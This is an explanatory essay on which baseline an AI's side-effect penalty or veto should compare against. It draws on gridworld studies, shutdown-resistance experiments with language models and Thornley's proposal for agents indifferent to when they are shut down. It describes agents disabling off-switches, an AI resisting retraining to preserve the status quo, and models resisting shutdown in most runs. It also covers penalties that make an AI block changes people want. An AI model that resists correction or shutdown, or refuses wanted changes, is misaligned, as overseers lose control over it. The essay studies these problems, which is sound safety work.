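A veto blocks changes for the worse, so it needs a baseline for judging what is worse. An AI that has run a city's water network for several years could compare a plan with at least three baselines: the network as it was on the day the AI took over, as it would be now if the AI had never acted, or as it will be if the AI does nothing from now on.

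Suppose that, without the AI, the council would have cleaned up the river itself, which the river standard scores at +2. Suppose too that the AI now runs the sewage works, and that if it stopped, sewage would pour into the river, which the standard scores at −50. The table shows how the river standard votes on the two plans from the opening example, with all scores measured from the day the AI took over.

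| Baseline | River score of the baseline | Repair the pipes (+1) | Build the reservoir (−3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day the AI took over | 0 | Approves | Vetoes |
| The present, had the AI never acted | +2 | Vetoes | Vetoes |
| The future, if the AI does nothing from now on | −50 | Approves | Approves |

With the last baseline, the veto no longer protects the river. The reservoir is bad for the river but much better than a flood of sewage, so it passes the river's standard. It will pass the other standards too if they are also measured against a failing network. The committee then picks the approved plan with the highest total, which is the reservoir. As a city comes to depend on an AI, doing nothing becomes a worse alternative, so a veto measured against it blocks less.

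### Three baselines in small test worlds

Researchers faced the same choice of baseline when they tried to stop AI from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. Designers can't list everything an AI should leave alone, so these researchers proposed subtracting a penalty for changing the world:

reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The number β sets the size of the penalty. An agent with this reward is a maximiser with no veto, but it needs a baseline as much as a veto committee does.

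*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in gridworlds, simple simulations where an agent moves from square to square. One of the paper's measures of deviation was how much harder it had become for the agent to reach other states. An agent that breaks a vase, for example, can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact.

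The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a hungry diner eats any dish that reaches the end of a conveyor belt. The agent had to walk to a goal square, and it could get there just as fast without touching the sushi. With the starting-state baseline and this measure of deviation, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the restaurant could never return to its starting state once the diner had eaten it.

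A veto committee could interfere in the same way if its members can veto doing nothing. For example, a member that objected to any loss of sushi since the start would veto doing nothing while the diner ate.

The second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem, since the diner would have eaten the dish anyway. But in another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so every further moment with an intact vase counted as a deviation.

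When Krakovna and colleagues penalised only permanent losses of options, the agent avoided this problem and left the vase safe, because taking it off the belt had destroyed no options. A veto committee would also leave it safe, since any member that cares about vases prefers an intact one. Agents undo good results because they penalise every difference from the baseline, so this is a problem for status-quo preference more than for inertia.

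The third baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced it along with a different measure of deviation, which they called attainable utility. The agent has a list of other goals it might one day need to pursue, and its penalty depends on how much an action changes its ability to pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

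Here Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The goals can be random. In one test, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner.

Turner and colleagues ran agents with all three baselines through five gridworlds. The table shows which agents behaved well.

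| Baseline | Kept the crate out of the corner | Avoided bumping into a person | Left its off-switch working | Left a rescued vase safe | Let a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Had it never acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| If it does nothing from now on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

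The failures match those in the sushi and vase tests. The agent that compared the world with its starting state blocked a pallet on its way to someone, and the agent that compared the world with one in which it had never acted put the rescued vase back on the belt.

In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents with the starting-state baseline left their off-switch alone, probably because disabling it was irreversible, but Turner and colleagues' agent disabled its switch. Whether an agent disables its off-switch therefore depends on details of the penalty as well as on the baseline. A gridworld with a handful of squares is weak evidence about which details would matter in a larger system.

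### What later work found

The third baseline did well in these tests, but it has a flaw. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that leaves a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent receives the penalty for this when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline now includes the broken vase and the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

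Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended comparing the world with a baseline in which the agent had never acted. They also replaced the penalty with a reward for staying able to do possible future tasks. Without the baseline, this reward led the agent to take the sushi every time, to keep it available for later. Adding the baseline removed the reward for tasks that would have become impossible anyway, and the agent left the diner alone. They also tested a version that used a neural network to estimate the rewards, which would suit larger problems better. There, the baseline cut the average number of interferences per run from 0.64 to 0.05.

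However, this brings back the problem of the agent that rescues a vase and then breaks it. Krakovna and colleagues suggested rewarding the agent for every moment after it completes the task, so that it has a reason to leave its results alone. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that such an agent would also gain a reason to avoid being turned off, since it keeps earning rewards as long as it runs.

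Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent should undo some of its own effects but not others. If it opened a door only to get to the shop, it should close the door afterwards, but if its task was to save a vase, it should not then break the vase. None of the three baselines distinguishes these cases. Lindner and colleagues suggest giving the agent a model of causes and effects and telling it not to undo anything that follows from reaching its goal. This works only for tasks with a clear end point, which running a city's water supply does not have.

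Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A self-driving car that stops steering on a motorway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues noticed a related problem in 2018. On a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, an agent that compares its actions with doing nothing gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The water AI's reservoir passes the river standard for the same reason.

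An agent with such a penalty can become less willing to act as it gets better at predicting consequences. In a chaotic world, even a small action eventually changes the weather, and an agent that could trace all these changes would be penalised for nearly everything it did. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering β may not help. As designers reduce it step by step, the agent might go straight from doing nothing to doing harm, with no safe setting among the ones they tried.

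### An AI that values the present

An AI that values the present state for its own sake would be like the agent with the starting-state baseline, but much more powerful. It would resist a vote to replace the water network, and for the same reason it would oppose new housing that needed new mains, or a plan to share the river with a neighbouring town.

The AI would have an even stronger reason to resist retraining. Suppose it expects a retrained version of itself to allow 30 changes to the network over the next decade, and counts each as a loss of 1. It would then accept any loss smaller than 30 to avoid being retrained. Shutting it down would have much the same effect, since it could no longer prevent changes to the network.

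An AI with inertia has no such bonus for the present, but it might still not accept correction. If its developers announce that they will shut it down tomorrow, doing nothing leads to shutdown, and the AI will resist if resisting is better by every standard it has. The water AI might expect household costs, drought supplies and the river all to get worse without it, and then no member would veto a plan to disable the switch. A committee agrees most easily on plans that all its members need, and most members need the AI to stay switched on.

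Turner and colleagues found a partial remedy in their off-switch test. An agent that avoids shutdown is better able to pursue its other goals than if it had done nothing. Penalizing it only for losing abilities therefore doesn't discourage it from disabling the switch, but penalizing any change in its abilities, including gains, does. With the right baseline, some attachment to the default course of events can make an AI easier to turn off. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that such a penalty can also keep an agent from making changes that people want.

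Tests of language models offer little evidence that they favour the status quo. In Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiment, the three most capable of the 13 models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had not been told to allow it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, observes that they were continuing a task they had been assigned. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, though Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen. Unclear instructions and a drive to finish the task explain these results better than a preference for the status quo.

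### Harm from standing by

An inert AI could do harm by failing to act. Most work on side effects deliberately excludes such harm. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) state that bad results of the default course of events do not count as side effects, because the agent did not cause them. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep a robot from breaking things, but less reassuring if the AI could easily have prevented a flood.

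A veto committee can prevent harm when prevention is better by every standard. If a water main is about to burst and closing a valve would cost nothing, no member objects. But if closing the valve would raise household bills by a few pence, the member who judges by cost can veto it, and 40 homes flood. This can happen even when the committee agrees that the flood would be a disaster by two of its standards. It differs from the omission bias that some language models showed in the tests described earlier, because it doesn't depend on the view that harm by omission is less bad.

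Slow decline is harder to notice. Suppose the river loses 0.1% of its fish each day, and the AI could stop this only by slightly raising bills. If its baseline resets every morning, each day's choice concerns only that day's 0.1%. After one year, 69% of the fish are left (0.999³⁶⁵), and after five years, 16%. Comparing the river with a world in which the AI had never acted would not reveal the loss either, because the fish would have died there too. Only a comparison with the starting state shows the whole loss, but an AI that held strictly to that baseline would also try to reverse changes that residents had chosen.

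Designers could protect the fish by fixing a starting level for that one standard and letting the others follow the city's decisions. But they would then have to list in advance which parts of the world people would want to keep and which they would want to change. Side-effects researchers hoped designers would not have to write a list much like this one.

Penalising an AI for side effects can also prevent good ones. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for affecting its surroundings. If it discovered a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, the penalty would discourage it from doing so, because nobody had asked for this and it would change the atmosphere.

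### The reversal test

In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to catch status-quo bias in ethical arguments. If someone believes that increasing a quantity would be bad overall, and that decreasing it would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount is best, or close to it. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

The chemical plant's AI refuses to remove carbon dioxide from the air. It would also refuse to needlessly release extra carbon dioxide, since that would change the atmosphere too. The AI fails the test because refusing both makes sense only if today's level is about right, and hardly any climate scientists think it is.

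Bostrom and Ord accept several kinds of reason for keeping things as they are. A quantity may have adapted to its surroundings over a long time, changing it may be costly, or a change may bring unknown risks. Work on side effects relies on the first kind of reason. It assumes, as Lindner and colleagues explain, that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. This is a good reason for a cleaning robot to leave the vases in a living room where they are, but a poor reason to leave the atmosphere alone, because nobody chose its present carbon dioxide level.

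Risk is a better defence. An AI that did not fully understand people's values or the climate might be right to refuse both changes until someone had checked them. But that would justify delaying and asking its operators, not refusing permanently.

Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test for cases where someone appeals to the costs or risks of change. Suppose a nearby factory starts leaking 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day, and the plant's AI captures the same amount to keep the level steady. Then someone repairs the leak. If the AI should keep capturing carbon dioxide after the repair, it is hard to see why it should not have started before the leak. An AI that always returned to the starting level would switch the equipment off.

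A veto committee with conflicting standards can fail the test without being biased, but the test is still useful for checking a single member. If the river standard vetoed both an increase and a decrease in fish, designers would have reason to suspect that it had learned to value the number of fish there were on the day its training ended.

### No preference about when to stop

Vetoes may lead an AI to resist shutdown when all its standards favour staying on. Elliott Thornley proposes using gaps in an AI's preferences differently, by training an agent to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later.

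Thornley starts from the difficulty of getting this result with complete preferences. An agent that can rank everything can be indifferent between a short life and a long one only when the two are exactly equal in value. A slight improvement to the long life would give the agent a reason to resist shutdown, and a slight improvement to the short one would give it a reason to seek shutdown. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the two lives, it still prefers neither after a slight improvement to one of them.

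Thornley would therefore train agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Consider an agent that makes paperclips, a standard example of a goal nobody would want a powerful AI to pursue. It prefers a one-day life with ten paperclips to a one-day life with eight. But it has no preference between a one-day life with eight and a ten-day life with a hundred, or even a million. Its preferences between lives of the same length make it useful, and its lack of preference between lives of different lengths is meant to keep it from caring whether it is shut down.

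Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will shut this agent down after one day, and otherwise it will run for ten days. It could block the off switch and cut the chance of early shutdown to 10%, but it would lose two paperclips by doing so.

| Option | Chance of a one-day life | Paperclips in one day | Paperclips in ten days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 50% | 10 | 100 | 55 |
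| Block the switch | 10% | 8 | 98 | 89 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the switch because 89 is more than 55. Thornley's agent ignores the change in the probabilities and compares the options for each length of life. Blocking the switch would leave it with eight paperclips instead of ten if it runs for one day, and 98 instead of 100 if it runs for ten. It would be worse off either way, so it leaves the switch alone. It has no reason to press the switch itself either, since that would also take effort and gain it nothing for either length of life.

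The agent behaves a little like a committee with one member for each possible length of life, all of whom object to wasting effort on the switch. This explains how Thornley can use gaps in the agent's preferences without inertia. The gaps remove the agent's reason to resist shutdown, and the effort that resisting would take gives it a reason not to.

By the same reasoning, the proposal could fail if blocking the switch had no downside for the agent, because the agent could then block it or not. If blocking the switch also gained the agent something within a single day, such as a room full of steel wire, the agent would block it to get the wire. Designers would have to make sure that resisting shutdown always had some downside for the agent and never brought it any other benefit.

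### Training results and a critique

Thornley defines an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. Training an agent to do this requires a small change to the usual method. The agent faces the same kind of situation many times and gets less reward if it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length. Because it cannot remember which lengths it chose before, it cannot alternate between them, so its best policy is to choose at random.

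Thorstad describes a test of this method by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others. Their agents collected coins in gridworlds where pressing a button made a run last longer. The researchers scored each agent on two measures. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices across the possible lengths *l*:

neutrality = −Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*)

With two run lengths, this measure is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both.

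This is encouraging, because the behaviour might have been impossible to train without making agents useless. But a gridworld agent cannot persuade anyone, copy itself or notice that it is being tested, and those abilities are why shutdown is a worry.

Thorstad objects to Cullen and colleagues' definition of usefulness. In one example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers two, a standard agent always presses the button and collects two, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. Both have a perfect usefulness score, because each collects all the coins it can in the time it has. If the long run offered 100 coins, the standard agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent would average 50.5, but both would still have perfect scores.

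Thorstad calls this loss of performance in return for safety a safety tax, and doubts that the safety is worth the loss. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss seems hard to avoid, because an agent that lengthens its run whenever more time would be valuable has the motive that the training is supposed to remove. People could recover some of the loss by setting the length of each run themselves, but they would have to judge when more time was worthwhile.

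Thorstad argues more broadly that nobody has yet shown that shutdown would be difficult in the cases that matter most, where an AI is about to cause a catastrophe and people ask it to stop. Thornley's shutdown theorem assumes that an agent doesn't intrinsically care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise want to keep running but prefer to stop if asked, either because it respects people's wishes or because an urgent request is good evidence that something is about to go wrong.

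Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, implies that agents will very probably avoid shutdown in some new situations. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Thorstad thinks this assumption is implausible for current AI. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

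These criticisms show that the case for expecting resistance is incomplete, and they fit the finding that clearer instructions made most models comply. They are weaker when an AI only partly shares human values. Thorstad's dog cares about its owner, but a committee whose members all resembled P, which scored the replacement of humanity at 300, would treat an urgent request to stop only as a sign that someone was about to interfere. Thornley's method is meant for AI whose values have turned out badly, so the fact that well-behaved models usually stop when asked is only weak evidence that the method is unnecessary.

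### Preserving human arrangements

Some people argue that AI should help preserve existing ways of life, for reasons other than simple attachment to the present. Two alignment researchers who place themselves in the field's conservative minority made this argument in 2025. They think most plans for aligned AI treat disagreements between people as problems to solve. They see conflicts between values as part of what makes life meaningful, and think an AI that removed every source of friction would also remove limits that people have good reason to want. A parent who sends a child to bed causes some unhappiness, but the child also learns from the rule that someone cares.

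They would like AI to support lasting institutions by helping communities settle disputes and keep up their norms. They also worry that norms erode through small concessions that are hard to reverse. Saying "yes" to a child once sets a precedent, and once most ten-year-olds have smartphones, a parent who refuses looks strange. Rules tend to disappear one by one when people defend each of them separately. An AI that reset its baseline each day would not help, because it would treat every concession as the new normal.

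Critics replied that valuing norms is not enough to preserve them, because once AI is highly capable, communities that refuse to adapt will lose resources to those that do. Preventing this would take either very slow progress in AI or a single power strong enough to enforce the old norms everywhere, which few conservatives would welcome. Another critic argued that people tolerate disagreement largely because they depend on one another, whereas a sufficiently capable AI would not depend on anyone.

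The researchers answered that they did not want eternal stasis and had not claimed their vision was achievable. They were asking what kind of future people should aim for, and they did not think the AI now under development would lead to a good one.

Another dispute was whether the researchers' opponents really want to abolish conflict. Critics often make this complaint about coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. A defender said that the proposal predicts some agreement but does not require it, and that the AI would help only where people's wishes did converge. The defender added that an argument against resolving conflict efficiently would also count against markets, mediation and democracy. The researchers agreed that conflict is not good in itself, but worried that an AI might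 settle disputes in people's place, and that something of value would be lost even if it reached the right answer.

This last point is the strongest part of their case. The researchers want to protect a process in which people argue, compromise and sometimes change their minds, and that does not require an AI that values today's arrangements. Such an AI would stop a community from changing its own rules, much as the gridworld agent stopped the diner from eating. Of the three baselines, the world as it would be if the AI had never acted comes closest to what the researchers want, since it leaves room for changes that people make themselves. But once a community has used AI for twenty years in its schools, courts and elections, nobody can say what its members would have decided without it.
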